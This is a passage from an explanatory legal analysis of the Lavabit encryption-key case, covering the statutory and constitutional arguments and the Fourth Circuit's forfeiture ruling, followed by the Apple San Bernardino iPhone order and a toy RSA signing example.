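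The government replied that a 1986 Senate report described the duty as covering whatever help was "necessary to effectuate the pen register order". It argued that it would be odd if Congress had put information out of reach just because a provider encrypted it on the way to the user. Neither side could point to anything about keys in the statute's history, unsurprisingly, since the law was about telephones. But a key is plainly "information", and a judge who followed the words of § 3124(b) would probably have sided with the government.

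The statute could also be read to have the provider collect the data itself, though neither side emphasized this reading. Section 3124(b) requires the provider to install the trap-and-trace device, and the definition covers a "device or process", which presumably includes a few lines of logging code. Levison's offer to log the target's metadata was therefore close to what the statute describes. The government more or less accepted this. It said in its brief that agents are usually "happy to let the provider use its own equipment and software", and that a company can keep its keys if it sets up its systems to carry out pen/trap orders. The two sides disagreed about what happens when a provider that could do the job itself first refuses and later offers to do it. Levison made his offer 15 days after he received the order. The statute requires help "forthwith" but does not specify whether a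 late offer counts.

### Was Lavabit free to build a system that was hard to tap?

In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone companies to build networks that the government can tap. The act exempts "information services", including email. The ACLU pointed out that the exemption was deliberate and that the FBI had agreed to it. A House committee had written that covering every provider of electronic communications was impractical and that law enforcement did not need it. When the FBI later asked Congress to extend the act to services such as encrypted email, Congress refused. The ACLU and Lavabit concluded that the company had no duty to make its service easy to wiretap.

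The U.S. Department of Justice agreed that CALEA did not apply to Lavabit and that the company could design its system as it pleased, but argued that the duty to assist with a pen/trap device was separate. It also cited the House and Senate reports on CALEA, which explained that a telephone company did not have to decrypt wiretapped communications "unless the carrier provided the encryption and can decrypt it". The reports traced this duty to the assistance clause in the Wiretap Act, which resembles the one in the pen/trap statute.

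The government was right that a provider can be free to choose its own encryption and still have to provide access to the encrypted data. But the reports describe a duty to decrypt, and a provider can decrypt one customer's traffic and hand over the result without giving anyone the key. The reports support an order to do what Levison offered better than they support an order to surrender the keys.

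Judge Hilton went further than the government and counted Lavabit's use of a shared key against the company. In his view, Lavabit could not reduce what the government was entitled to by building a system that made it difficult to obtain. This makes sense as a general rule, because otherwise a company could escape any order by making it hard to carry out.

But Hilton was wrong to treat the shared key as peculiar to Lavabit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2013) that websites normally use a single private key for all their users. Facebook had one key for about 1.26 billion people, with a certificate valid for nearly three years. If sharing a key among users weakens a company's objection to surrendering it, almost every company on the internet has a weak objection. Lavabit was unusual in choosing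 not to log metadata, and it had offered to log it for one account.

### Is a provider's key information about a customer?

The SCA lets the government obtain two kinds of material from an email provider: the contents of communications and "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber". The warrant was valid only if the TLS keys were one or the other.

Lavabit argued that the keys were neither contents nor information pertaining to a subscriber. It said they weren't contents, just as a safe's combination isn't part of the safe's contents. It also said they didn't pertain to a subscriber, because only the company knew them and they weren't specific to any customer. Lavabit quoted a decision from earlier in 2013 in which the same appeals court had described information pertaining to a subscriber as the subscriber's "name, address, length of subscription, and other like data".

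The U.S. Department of Justice defended the warrant under the second category. It argued that the IP addresses customers have connected from pertain to them, even if they don't know those addresses. A customer's telephone records also pertain to the customer, it said, even though they contain the numbers of other people. It added that the 2013 decision had only given examples. Finally, it argued that a law meant to give investigators access to communications would fail if they couldn't get what they needed to decrypt them.

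The telephone example doesn't fit because a call record results from a particular customer's call, whereas Lavabit's TLS keys would have been the same if the target had never opened an account. If information pertains to a subscriber whenever it helps protect that subscriber's data, the category also includes the administrator's passwords and the code for the office alarm. Congress could have written a law that broad, but "pertaining to a subscriber" would be an odd way to word it.

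The argument from purpose is better but incomplete, because the SCA mainly concerns records and messages that a provider has stored, while the TLS keys protected traffic travelling to and from the server. The part of the warrant that covered stored data fits the statute better, because each customer's storage key pertained to that subscriber however the statute is read.

The government argued that even if the warrant was invalid, the pen/trap order required Lavabit to turn over the same keys. Since the pen/trap statute is the better fit, the government probably didn't need the Stored Communications Act.

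### Can a warrant reach something that isn't evidence?

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and to describe specifically what the police may search and seize. Both sides accepted that a warrant can cover the property of innocent people. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court let police search a newspaper for evidence of other people's crimes. The two sides disagreed about what police may look for once they have a warrant.

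Lavabit relied on the statement in *Zurcher* that a valid warrant seeks the "fruits, instrumentalities, or evidence of a crime". It argued that its keys were none of these, because they were lawful to own, the target had never had them, and prosecutors were not going to show them to a jury. Lavabit compared the keys to the secret formula for Coca-Cola. It also argued that if the government could seize anything that might help an investigation, it could demand the diaries of a suspect's friends to learn what the suspect did on certain days.

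The U.S. Department of Justice replied that *Zurcher* had not given a complete list. In *Warden v. Hayden* (1967), the Supreme Court asked only whether the evidence sought would "aid in a particular apprehension or conviction". Judges also routinely let agents take passwords and encryption keys. In *United States v. Scarfo* (2001), two warrants let agents record a suspect's keystrokes to get the passphrase for an encrypted file.

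*Hayden* helps the government less than it appears to, because the sentence the government quoted is still about "evidence". *Scarfo* also differs from Lavabit's case, since the passphrase opened only the suspect's file. But the practice of taking keys does show that when police have a warrant to search something locked, courts generally let them unlock it without asking whether the key is evidence. The Coca-Cola comparison fails because the formula, unlike Lavabit's keys, doesn't open anything the police have a right to search. The problem with Lavabit's keys was that they also opened much else.

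EFF also argued that Lavabit could assert its customers' privacy because it controlled the servers and had built its business on protecting that privacy. In a 2012 case, another appeals court had suggested that a company's promise of privacy might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena. Lawfare's *Encryption Keys and Surveillance*, citing Kerr, argued instead that companies holding other people's data generally can't assert constitutional protection for them. It also argued that the government could probably get keys from a service provider, at least to decrypt data it had already lawfully seized.

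EFF also argued that taking a copy of the keys was itself a seizure, regardless of customers' rights. The keys belonged to Lavabit and were valuable because nobody else had them. When the government took a copy, Lavabit lost exclusive control over its own traffic. EFF seems right that this was a seizure, but a seizure under a valid warrant is lawful, so the argument leaves open whether the warrant was valid.

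### One account or 400,000?

Lavabit called the warrant a general warrant, which lets officials search wherever they like and which the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. Its lawyers compared it to making a hotel install glass doors on every room so that the government could watch one guest. EFF compared it to a warrant to search every house in a city for one suspect's papers.

The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the warrant was as specific as it could be. It covered whatever was needed to decrypt one account, and Lavabit had no difficulty working out what that was. The brief repeated James Trump's assurance that software would filter out everyone else's data before any human saw it. An agent who looked at more than the order allowed would be committing a crime. The government cited *Dalia v. United States* (1979), where the Supreme Court held that a warrant doesn't have to specify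 how agents will carry it out. It also cited a law review article by Kerr on the Court's reluctance to judge warrants by what the police might hypothetically do. The government argued that any search could lead to abuse, since an officer could, for example, seize a gun under a warrant and later use it in a crime.

EFF replied that a promise to behave well is not a legal limit. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court had refused to save an unconstitutional law on the strength of the government's promise to use it responsibly. EFF suggested conditions that would have been better than a promise, taken from a judge's opinion in another computer search case:

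- The government would use only evidence of the crime that had justified the warrant.
- The technicians who held the key would work separately from the investigators.
- They would follow a set method for deciding what to pass on.
- The government would destroy or return everything else.

EFF understated the existing limits by calling them a promise. The pen/trap order covered one account, and the Wiretap Act punishes unauthorized interception. These rules limited what agents could do with the traffic, but EFF's conditions would also have controlled who held the keys. Hilton could have imposed similar conditions on August 1 without hindering the investigation much.

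The comparison with the gun is also weak. Police already have guns, and people usually notice when someone fires one. The keys gave the FBI access it didn't have before, and anyone who misused them with a passive tap would have left no trace that a Lavabit user could find. The usual remedy for an unlawful search is to challenge it afterwards, which is hard for people who never learn of the search.

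The government also did not fully explain why scanning every user's traffic was not a search of every user. Its brief relied on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, and on later cases that applied the same idea to email addresses. But to find the target's metadata, the FBI's device would have had to decrypt other users' sessions, including their messages and passwords, which *Smith* does not cover. The government needed a further rule that scanning messages by machine is not a search if the machine discards them before any person sees them. That rule may be defensible, but cases about telephone numbers and email addresses did not establish it.

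The government replied more sharply to Lavabit's other hotel comparison, in which the police demand the master key to search one room. It wrote that the comparison depended on the room having its own key, whereas Lavabit had only a master key. The government was right about the keys, but a hotel manager with only a master key can still open one room for the police.

The government had written that a business can't stop a search "by locking its front gate". Web Policy's *Saving Your Cryptographic Front Door* (2013) agreed but argued that the business has a right to keep its gate intact. It cited *Wilson v. Arkansas* (1995), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that whether officers knock and announce themselves affects whether a search is reasonable. Officers ordinarily have to give people a chance to open the door before forcing their way in.

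This comparison is better than most in the briefs, but it doesn't clearly favor Lavabit. The principle gives a provider the first chance to collect the data itself, but it doesn't set how long the government has to wait. Levison took two weeks after the FBI approached him to offer to collect the data. By August 1, though, Lavabit had a lawyer in court renewing the offer, and Hilton could have ordered the company to have the code ready by a set date or surrender the keys.

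### The First Amendment argument

Empeopled (2013), a startup whose discussion website had a little over 1,000 users, argued in a supporting brief that the case was about political privacy. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership lists, because people would be afraid to join if the state could get their names. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets. Empeopled argued that dissidents now relied on online services for the same kind of protection.

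Empeopled therefore asked for strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which would have required the government to show that it had a compelling reason to take the keys and had narrowly tailored its demand to that reason. Empeopled cited the closure of the legal website Groklaw and of an American company's consumer VPN service, which hid customers' internet traffic, as evidence that the demand had frightened other services.

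*NAACP* differs from Lavabit's case because Alabama wanted the names of the members, whereas the FBI had permission to look at one account. The Supreme Court has also been less protective when someone resists a criminal investigation. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), it made reporters testify to grand juries despite their warnings that sources would stop talking. So a court probably would not have applied strict scrutiny. If it had, the government would have struggled to explain why a demand affecting 400,000 people was narrow enough when Lavabit had offered to log one account.

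### Does ruining a business count as a burden?

The main case on burdens is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The Supreme Court upheld an order making a telephone company provide a line for a pen register, but said that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties. The order was reasonable because complying took little effort and did not disrupt the company's service, and the company was reimbursed in full. The company also used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud, so the Court did not think the company could find the request offensive.

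The ACLU admitted that surrendering the keys caused no technical disruption, but argued that customers would leave Lavabit once the public learned that the government had them. Lavabit competed with large companies that offered free email and far more storage, and the ACLU said security was its only advantage.

The ACLU's example was Hushmail, a Canadian company that had once dominated the market for encrypted webmail. Several years earlier, the US Drug Enforcement Administration had used a treaty to obtain a Canadian court order requiring Hushmail to secretly capture several users' passwords and decrypt their mail. The demand on Lavabit was broader because it affected all of its users. Hushmail survived, but according to the ACLU the publicity destroyed its reputation for security.

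The U.S. Department of Justice said that the SCA's rule against undue burdens applied to a different type of court order, not to warrants. But it accepted the ACLU's broader point that courts can't impose unreasonable burdens on third parties. This concession was significant because the ACLU could cite only a dissenting opinion to show that *New York Telephone* applied to orders under surveillance statutes.

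The government then argued that the burden on Lavabit was small. Lavabit had told Hilton that the demand "could" destroy the business, not that it would have to close within days. The government had also agreed that Lavabit could replace its keys after the surveillance, and said that doing so would have put the company back in "exactly the position" it was in before.

In a follow-up post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, Kerr listed the arrangement among several "provocative facts" that were missing from Lavabit's brief and that he thought would count against the company with the judges.

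But new keys would not have undone the damage. The old keys would still have decrypted many existing recordings, and Lavabit would have had to keep the surrender secret until the surveillance ended. The ACLU noted that Texas law would then have required Lavabit to disclose the breach as soon as the gag order allowed.

The government argued that Lavabit would not have deceived anyone by staying open, because it had warned in its privacy policy that it would obey court orders. But according to Lavabit, the policy covered only information relating "to an individual user" that the law compelled the company to disclose. A customer who read that would not have expected Lavabit to give the government the means to read everyone's traffic.

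The government's best argument was that if harm to a business model counted as a burden, as Lavabit claimed, a company could gain immunity from legal demands by advertising that it would ignore them. A bank could attract plenty of customers by promising to ignore subpoenas, but nobody thinks its lost profits would excuse it from obeying them.

The government's argument holds for customers who leave because they learn that a company obeyed a lawful order about a suspect, as happened to Hushmail, and that loss shouldn't count. It doesn't hold for customers who leave because the order made their own accounts less secure. That harm doesn't depend on what the company advertised. Neither Google nor Facebook sold itself mainly on privacy, yet both told reporters in 2013 that they had never given the government their private keys, according to the ACLU. A court weighing burdens ought to count this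 second kind of harm, especially when there is a way to avoid it.

Hushmail helped with surveillance of only a few users, and by the ACLU's account its reputation never recovered. That weakens EFF's argument, made in support of Lavabit, that logging the target's metadata would have preserved the company's business model. Levison's offer would have protected his other customers, but it is less clear whether it would have saved his company.

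### The subpoena

A grand jury subpoena should have been the easiest way to get the keys. Prosecutors can issue one without first showing a judge probable cause, and a court will cancel it only if it is "unreasonable or oppressive". Kerr called Lavabit's attack on the subpoena its weakest argument and was surprised that the company spent less than two pages on it.

*The Lavabit Brief* (2013), a post on the criminal law blog Simple Justice, quoted Kerr's reasoning at length. Kerr argued that Lavabit was calling the subpoena oppressive "precisely because it would work" and let the government carry out surveillance that the law allowed. Kerr knew of no authority for letting a company announce a strategy and then resist any subpoena that interfered with it. Kerr wrote that "the personal ideology or the business model of the subpoena recipient" can't be the test of what is oppressive.

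A Simple Justice post argued that this mischaracterized the problem. Lavabit was a lawful business, it said, and the government was destroying it to get information about someone else. The post reasoned that if a subpoena can be oppressive because it demands too many pages, it can also be oppressive because it ruins the company. But it conceded that Lavabit's brief had barely made this argument.

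EFF cited *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), in which the Supreme Court recognized that a subpoena could be unreasonable if it would "put a stop to the business of that company". It also cited the appeals court hearing Lavabit's case, which had previously written that people who object to a subpoena should first make reasonable efforts to negotiate its terms. EFF argued that Levison had done this when he offered to log the data.

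EFF also answered Hilton's question about why the government should trust Levison. It pointed out that every subpoena depends on trust, because the recipient searches the files and decides what to hand over. This is a fair point, though metadata is a harder case than paper. Investigators may later find a document that a company hid, but they can't recover metadata if the provider never recorded it.

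Kerr was right on the main point that a company can't exempt itself by choosing a business model. But at least in the passages Simple Justice quoted, he considers only the subpoena's burden on Lavabit, not its burden on the other users, who had announced no strategy and were not under investigation. EFF warned that if a subpoena was enough to get Lavabit's keys, it would also be enough to get those of Facebook, Google, Amazon or Bank of America.

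The courts never tested this, because the government had withdrawn the subpoena and told the appeals court in its brief that it was no longer at issue. In the follow-up post, Kerr called the withdrawal "very helpful to Lavabit" because it removed the most straightforward reason why Levison had to disclose the keys. Kerr also thought it removed the arguments about burden, because those applied to the subpoena. That conclusion was too quick, because the government had already accepted in the same brief that a court could not use a warrant to impose an unreasonable burden either.

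## What did the appeals court decide?

On April 16, 2014, a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in Virginia and four other states, unanimously upheld the contempt finding against Lavabit and Levison. The panel did not decide whether the government could demand the keys. Judge Agee wrote that Lavabit had never challenged the pen/trap order in the trial court and could not do so for the first time on appeal.

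The court could have reviewed the order to surrender the keys. In the Fourth Circuit, someone appealing a civil contempt finding may also challenge the order they disobeyed, unless they had an earlier chance to appeal it. Levison's compliance did not end the case, because he and Lavabit might still have had to pay the fine. Appeals judges normally decide legal questions without deferring to the trial judge.

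Lavabit lost that fresh review through forfeiture (which Agee also calls "waiver"), the rule that a party usually can't use an argument on appeal that it didn't raise in the trial court. The rule gives the trial judge a chance to get the answer right and the other side a chance to present evidence. It also stops a party from holding back a second argument in case the first fails. Agee thought the rule mattered even more in contempt cases, because a party that defies a court should at least tell that court what is wrong with its order.

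### Levison's one sentence

At the July 16 hearing, Levison told Judge Hilton that his only objection had been to handing over the keys, because that "would compromise all of the secure communications in and out of ...". Agee found no other objection in the trial record to surrendering the keys under the pen/trap order, and called this one a "vague statement of personal preference". Levison had described a harm without giving a legal reason, but on appeal his lawyers argued that the pen/trap statute gave Hilton no power to demand the keys.

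Lavabit's lawyers answered in the *Reply Brief of Appellants* (2013) that this was a new argument for an old claim. They relied on *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which the Supreme Court said that a party can support a properly presented claim with any argument. The property owners in *Yee* had first argued that a city took their property by physical occupation, and later by regulation. Agee replied that both of their arguments addressed whether the city had taken the property, while Levison's worry about his network and his lawyers' reading of the statute addressed different questions.

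Agee was right that *Yee* doesn't extend this far. If "I object to giving up the keys" preserved every possible reason for objecting, the preservation rule would mean very little. But Levison's statement came close to one legal argument, that the order placed an undue burden on his company, and arguably preserved it against the pen/trap order. Agee acknowledged this in a footnote, then pointed out that on appeal Lavabit's lawyers had argued burden only against the warrant.

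The better reply from Lavabit's lawyers was that the prosecutors and Hilton had steered them away from the pen/trap order. Hilton said on July 16 that his initial order "ordered nothing but that the pen register be put in place". When he said he didn't need to decide whether it covered the keys, because he had issued the warrant, the prosecutor answered, "Correct." Lavabit's lawyers therefore attacked the warrant and the subpoena. They told the appeals court that if anyone had waived the issue, it was the government.

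Agee knew of no case that excused a party because its opponent had "induced" it to forfeit an argument, and he didn't think that had happened here. In its written answer to Lavabit's motion, the government had listed four separate legal obligations to produce the keys, including the pen/trap order and the second June 28 order enforcing it. Hilton then cited both the warrant and the pen/trap order in his written order of August 1. A written order overrides what a judge says in a hearing, so if Lavabit thought Hilton had made a mistake, it should have asked him to correct it.

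This is a convincing answer for the period after July 31, when the government filed its response. Agee's other point is weaker. He noted that Lavabit's lawyer, Jesse Binnall, had conceded on August 1 that the government was entitled to the target's information, which probably led Hilton to think that nobody disputed the pen/trap order. But Binnall conceded the government's right to the metadata in order to contest its demand for the keys, and Hilton almost certainly knew that Lavabit objected to surrendering them.

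### The plain-error test

The Fourth Circuit will reverse a civil judgment on a forfeited argument only if the argument establishes "fundamental error" or a denial of fundamental justice. Agee did not need to define fundamental error precisely, because it is harder to show than "plain error", the standard for criminal cases. A party that can't show plain error can't show fundamental error either. Plain error has four parts:

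1. The trial court made an error.
2. The error is plain, meaning that it is clear or obvious under current law.
3. The error affected the party's substantial rights, which ordinarily means that it changed the outcome.
4. The error seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings.

Lavabit never argued, in its briefs or at the appeal hearing, that Hilton had plainly erred. Agee treated the point as abandoned, so the court never applied the plain-error test to the demand for the keys.

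The omission probably made no difference. On the second part, the U.S. Department of Justice had already pointed out that Lavabit's own brief described the issues as ones "of first impression", and an error can't be obvious if no court has ever ruled on the question. The third part would have been difficult too, because the warrant demanded the same keys. Even without the pen/trap order, Lavabit would have had to surrender them unless the warrant was also invalid.

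The test therefore helps people least when their legal question is new. A provider that receives a kind of demand no court has examined has to raise its legal arguments in the trial court, because it has almost no chance of showing plain error on appeal.

Another appeals court did apply the plain-error test to a demand for decryption. In *United States of America v. Apple MacPro Computer*, decided in 2017, a man suspected of possessing child pornography had refused to unlock two encrypted hard drives and was in jail for contempt. He had not argued in the trial court that the All Writs Act (a statute that lets courts issue orders to give effect to their other orders) could not properly be used to make him decrypt them. The Third Circuit said it would review the issue for plain error at most, then analyzed the law anyway and concluded that the magistrate judge had not plainly erred.

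If the Fourth Circuit had taken that route, Lavabit would probably still have lost. Prosecutors could then have cited a published opinion in which three judges reviewed a demand for a provider's master keys and saw no obvious problem. That opinion would not have held such demands lawful, but it would have helped the government more than the one Agee wrote, so opponents of such demands may have been better off with the question unanswered.

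### Why the court left the warrant alone

Hilton had based his order on two independent grounds, the pen/trap order and the warrant, and he held Lavabit in contempt for violating both. Because Lavabit's challenge to the pen/trap order failed, winning on the warrant would not have overturned the contempt finding. Agee added that courts should not decide constitutional questions when they can resolve a case without doing so.

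Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* described the court's choice not to rule on the warrant as a deft dodge. The choice was convenient for the court, but nothing Agee wrote about the warrant could have affected the contempt finding.

As a result, the court never considered Lavabit's best-preserved arguments. In its written motion to Hilton, the company had objected that the warrant was a general warrant, that the keys were immaterial to the investigation and that the demand was too burdensome. Hilton had rejected the motion, so an appeals court could have reviewed these objections.

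The government said Lavabit had also forfeited its argument that the Stored Communications Act didn't cover keys, because its motion had discussed the standards for a different kind of court order under the same act. Agee appeared to agree, writing that Lavabit had never challenged Hilton's authority under either statute, except possibly with its burden argument. So even if the court had reached the warrant, it might not have addressed whether the act covers encryption keys.

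### Lavabit's reasons for an exception

Lavabit asked the court to use its discretion to hear the pen/trap argument anyway. Its lawyers said the argument raised a pure question of law, that Levison had no lawyer when the issue first came up, and that the case was of "immense public concern".

Agee answered mainly that the court's own precedent, the 1997 case *In re Celotex*, made plain error the minimum standard, which none of Lavabit's reasons could lower. He also addressed each reason individually.

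Some appeals courts will hear a forfeited argument if it is purely legal, since no further evidence is needed. Lavabit cited decisions from the Third and Eleventh Circuits, and Agee acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit sometimes does this. But he said the Fourth Circuit had taken a stricter view since 1940. He also doubted that Lavabit's argument was purely legal, because deciding how much help a provider owes would involve factual questions about the technology.

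He was partly right, because whether the word "information" in the statute can include a private key is a question of law. But whether the FBI needed the keys is a question of fact, and the two sides disagreed about it. The government said that its device couldn't identify the target's data without them. Lavabit said in its reply brief that the device "worked as designed" and was already recording the network addresses that communications came from. Hilton had made no detailed findings that the appeals judges could use to choose between these accounts.

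Agee wrote that courts read the filings of people without lawyers generously but still require them to raise their arguments. He pointed to Lavabit's "on-again-off-again relationship" with its lawyers and noted that neither the company nor Levison had ever claimed to be unable to afford one. He added that a company can appear in federal court only through a lawyer, so Hilton probably should not have let Levison speak for Lavabit on July 16. If so, it seems unfair to blame the company for what Levison left out that day, but his one sentence couldn't have preserved anything for the company either. Lavabit's first proper chance to object was the motion Binnall filed on July 25.

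As for public concern, Agee said that judges have no objective way to tell which cases are important enough for an exception. He added that a question's importance to the public is a reason not to decide it on an incomplete record. This was his strongest answer, because a ruling on master keys would have affected every online service in the circuit, and the judges didn't know what the FBI's device could do without the keys.

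### Was the outcome too harsh?

Levison (2016), in *Statement on Lavabit Citation in Apple Case*, called the ground for the court's decision a "contrived procedural technicality" and complained that the proceeding was secret and that he had been given only a week to prepare.

Agee cited decades of decisions applying the forfeiture rule, including in contempt cases, and the government had devoted several pages of its brief to it. Lavabit's lawyers knew that forfeiture might decide the appeal, and they had a chance to respond in their reply brief.

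Levison (2014) had given a fuller account two years earlier in *Secrets, lies and Snowden's email*. He wrote that he needed a week to find a suitable lawyer, who couldn't appear because the summons to Virginia arrived less than a day after they were first in contact. The case was under seal, so he could tell only lawyers that he needed one, and he spent hours explaining the facts to a dozen of them. The firm he eventually hired had a few days to prepare. According to Levison, the court barred it from consulting outside experts and didn't provide a transcript of the July 16 hearing for two months.

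He also wrote that Hilton held him in contempt without a hearing, and that the appeals court then ruled against him because he hadn't objected to the contempt. He was right about the hearing, since Hilton granted the sanctions before Lavabit could respond, but he misdescribed the appeals court's ruling. Agee faulted Lavabit for not challenging the pen/trap order, which it could have done at any time from June 28. A hearing on August 5 would have given the company one more chance to do so.

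Several lawyers thought Levison was largely to blame. Just Security, which was sympathetic to Lavabit, concluded that anyone in his position should get good legal counsel immediately. Simple Justice's *The Empty “Lavabit” Threat* (2016) argued more bluntly that a company selling privacy from the government should have expected such a demand and known whom to call. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and lawyers at Stanford later helped Levison for free, but by then he had lost in the trial court. A reader commented on the Simple Justice post that preparing for a fight that may never come costs more than finding help once it has started. The author replied that criminal lawyers take emergency cases all the time.

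Simple Justice is persuasive about the first two weeks. The gag allowed Levison to talk to lawyers, and the groups that later helped him had many. But the lack of a lawyer doesn't fully explain the loss, because Lavabit had one when it filed the motion to quash. One paragraph in that motion arguing that the pen/trap statute doesn't authorize a demand for keys would have preserved the argument for appeal.

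Binnall's omission is understandable. He was new to the case and had no transcript. When the subject had last come up in court, Hilton had said that the pen/trap order didn't cover the keys. The government's filing to the contrary arrived the day before the hearing. Hilton then gave Lavabit about 24 hours to comply, and held it in contempt on the first working day after the deadline. Agee's suggestion that Lavabit should have asked Hilton to revise his order was legally sound, but Lavabit would have had very little time to do so.

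The man in the Third Circuit case had a better chance to protect himself than Levison did. He had a lawyer, the magistrate judge warned him in writing that he could lose his right to appeal if he didn't object, and the court held a hearing before jailing him for contempt. Levison got no such warning on July 16 and no hearing on August 5.

On balance, the Fourth Circuit applied its ordinary rules correctly. The harshness came mostly from the speed and secrecy of the proceedings in Hilton's court, which Agee barely discusses in his opinion. One of the appeals judges criticized the FBI agents at the hearing, IAPP reported, but Agee faults only Levison, who "dallied", for the delay. A court in a circuit with a looser rule on legal questions could have heard Lavabit's argument and still followed its own rules.

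Under the Fourth Circuit's *Notice of Judgment* (2014), Lavabit had 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Levison wrote in May that the Supreme Court traditionally declines to review decisions that rest on procedure. He apparently didn't ask it to, since Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*, a record of the case and related proceedings, lists no Supreme Court docket. The record also shows that Hilton did not lift the last gag orders on Levison until June 2016.

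### What the ruling binds later courts to do

Because the Fourth Circuit published the opinion, it binds federal trial courts in the circuit and later panels of the same court. Its rules are about appeals:

- A party must state the specific legal ground for an objection in the trial court. Describing the harm isn't enough to preserve an argument about the court's authority.
- A party appealing a civil contempt finding must show at least plain error to win on a forfeited argument, and a party that doesn't argue plain error abandons it.
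- If a contempt finding rests on two independent grounds, one is enough to uphold it.

The Clearinghouse's summary of the court's holdings mentions only Lavabit's failure to preserve its objection, the notice it had received, and its failure to argue plain error. The ruling does not establish that the pen/trap statute covers encryption keys, that the government can obtain them with a warrant, or that the Fourth Amendment allows the government to take them.

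Agee wrote in his last paragraph that the district court "did not err" in holding Lavabit in contempt, because Lavabit had left itself no basis for challenging the pen/trap order. That conclusion did not amount to approval of the demand for the keys.

Hilton ordered Lavabit to surrender the keys, and the appeal left that order in place. Prosecutors can cite it as an example of a court making a provider give up its keys, but no other judge has to follow it, because a trial judge's order binds only the parties to the case.

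The opinion also contains material that a provider could use. Agee recognized that TLS does not protect against an outsider who has the private key, and that because Lavabit's users all used the same keys, a single leak could put all of them at risk. Just Security welcomed this as a sign that the court understood the technology. But these passages appear in the background section, and Agee never weighed the risk to other users against the government's need for the data.

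As a result, no appeals court had decided whether the ACLU was right about Lavabit. After the ruling, ACLU lawyer Brian Hauss said in a statement published by Common Dreams (2014) that it was still clear that there were limits on forcing "innocent service providers" to take part in surveillance, and that the government had exceeded them.

Later courts seem to have used the case for its procedural rule. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Rodney Reep* (2019), a criminal defendant wanted documents in his case unsealed, then recast this on appeal as a request for grand jury materials. The judges refused to consider the new version, quoting Agee's "settled rule" that they don't hear issues raised for the first time on appeal. *Reep* had nothing to do with encryption, and the opinion is unpublished, so it isn't binding. The Third Circuit's 2017 case on the encrypted hard drives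 was much closer to Lavabit's situation, but the court didn't cite Lavabit in the body of its opinion.

No court appears to have cited the ruling as authority for making a provider surrender its keys. The Justice Department came closer to using it that way in 2016, in a footnote in its dispute with Apple. That footnote prompted Levison's complaint about a "contrived" technicality. Simple Justice criticized Levison but agreed with him that the decision was not a precedent for such a demand.

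## Who else has been asked for master keys or source code?

The footnote appeared in a dispute over a locked iPhone. In December 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. One of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used the phone for his job with the county. The county owned the phone and agreed to a search, and the FBI had a warrant. But Farook was dead, nobody else knew the passcode, and the phone might have been set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

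### The order to Apple

On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to give the FBI three things:

- a way to stop the phone erasing its data
- a way to submit passcode guesses electronically instead of typing them
- no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware itself required

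According to Apple's published security guide, the hardware limited passcode guesses to about one every 80 milliseconds. At that speed, a computer can try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 15 minutes.

The order required Apple to write software that would run only on Farook's phone, not to hand over a key. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while the FBI connected remotely, and could use another method if the FBI agreed. This arrangement was similar to Levison's 2013 offer to collect the target's data himself.

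The legal basis was different from Lavabit's. The pen/trap statute covers live communications, and the Stored Communications Act covers data that a provider holds, but Farook's data was on a phone that the FBI already had. Prosecutors therefore relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other lawful orders, such as search warrants. When courts apply it to a third party, they follow the Supreme Court's 1977 *New York Telephone* decision and consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs its help.

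Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The US Justice Department's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) called this a small burden for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay. It cited a 1980 case in which the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bound Pym, had upheld an order making a telephone company program its computers to trace calls.

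Apple (2016) replied that the "programming" in that case consisted of a technician using a teletypewriter, and that in a similar case it took less than a minute. The telephone companies could already trace calls and did so themselves, whereas Apple would have to design and test an operating system that it considered too dangerous to create. The government pointed out that the tracing programs must have taken longer to develop than to enter. That's probably true, but the companies had developed them for their own purposes, so Apple's argument was stronger.

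### What a signing key would allow

An iPhone runs system software only if Apple has signed it. The small RSA key from the earlier TLS example shows how signing works. Its public numbers are n = 33 and e = 3, and its private exponent is d = 7.

To sign a piece of software, Apple reduces it to a short fingerprint, or hash. Suppose the fingerprint is 4. Apple computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 16, which is the signature. The phone has the public numbers, 3 and 33, so it computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. It then computes the software's fingerprint itself, also gets 4, and runs the software because the two match.

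If someone alters the software, its fingerprint changes to, say, 5. The old signature still gives 4, so the phone rejects the software. Someone who knows d can compute 5⁷, divide by 33 and use the remainder, 14, as a new signature, which the phone will accept. With a key of realistic size, someone without d can't work out a valid signature.

Apple could also have used the signature to limit its software to one phone. The software would have contained the identifier of Farook's phone, and changing the identifier would have changed the fingerprint and invalidated the signature. A stolen copy would not have run on anyone else's phone, but someone with the signing key could have signed another copy for any phone.

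Apple's signing key lets its holder make phones trust software that didn't come from Apple, but it doesn't decrypt anything, unlike Lavabit's TLS keys when they were used with RSA key exchange. Writing such software is much easier with Apple's source code, the human-readable instructions from which the company builds its operating system. Reuters' *This Could Be the Government's 'Nuclear Option' in Its Fight With Apple* (2016) explained that with both, the government could write its own spying software and trick any iPhone into installing it, and the owner would have no way to tell.

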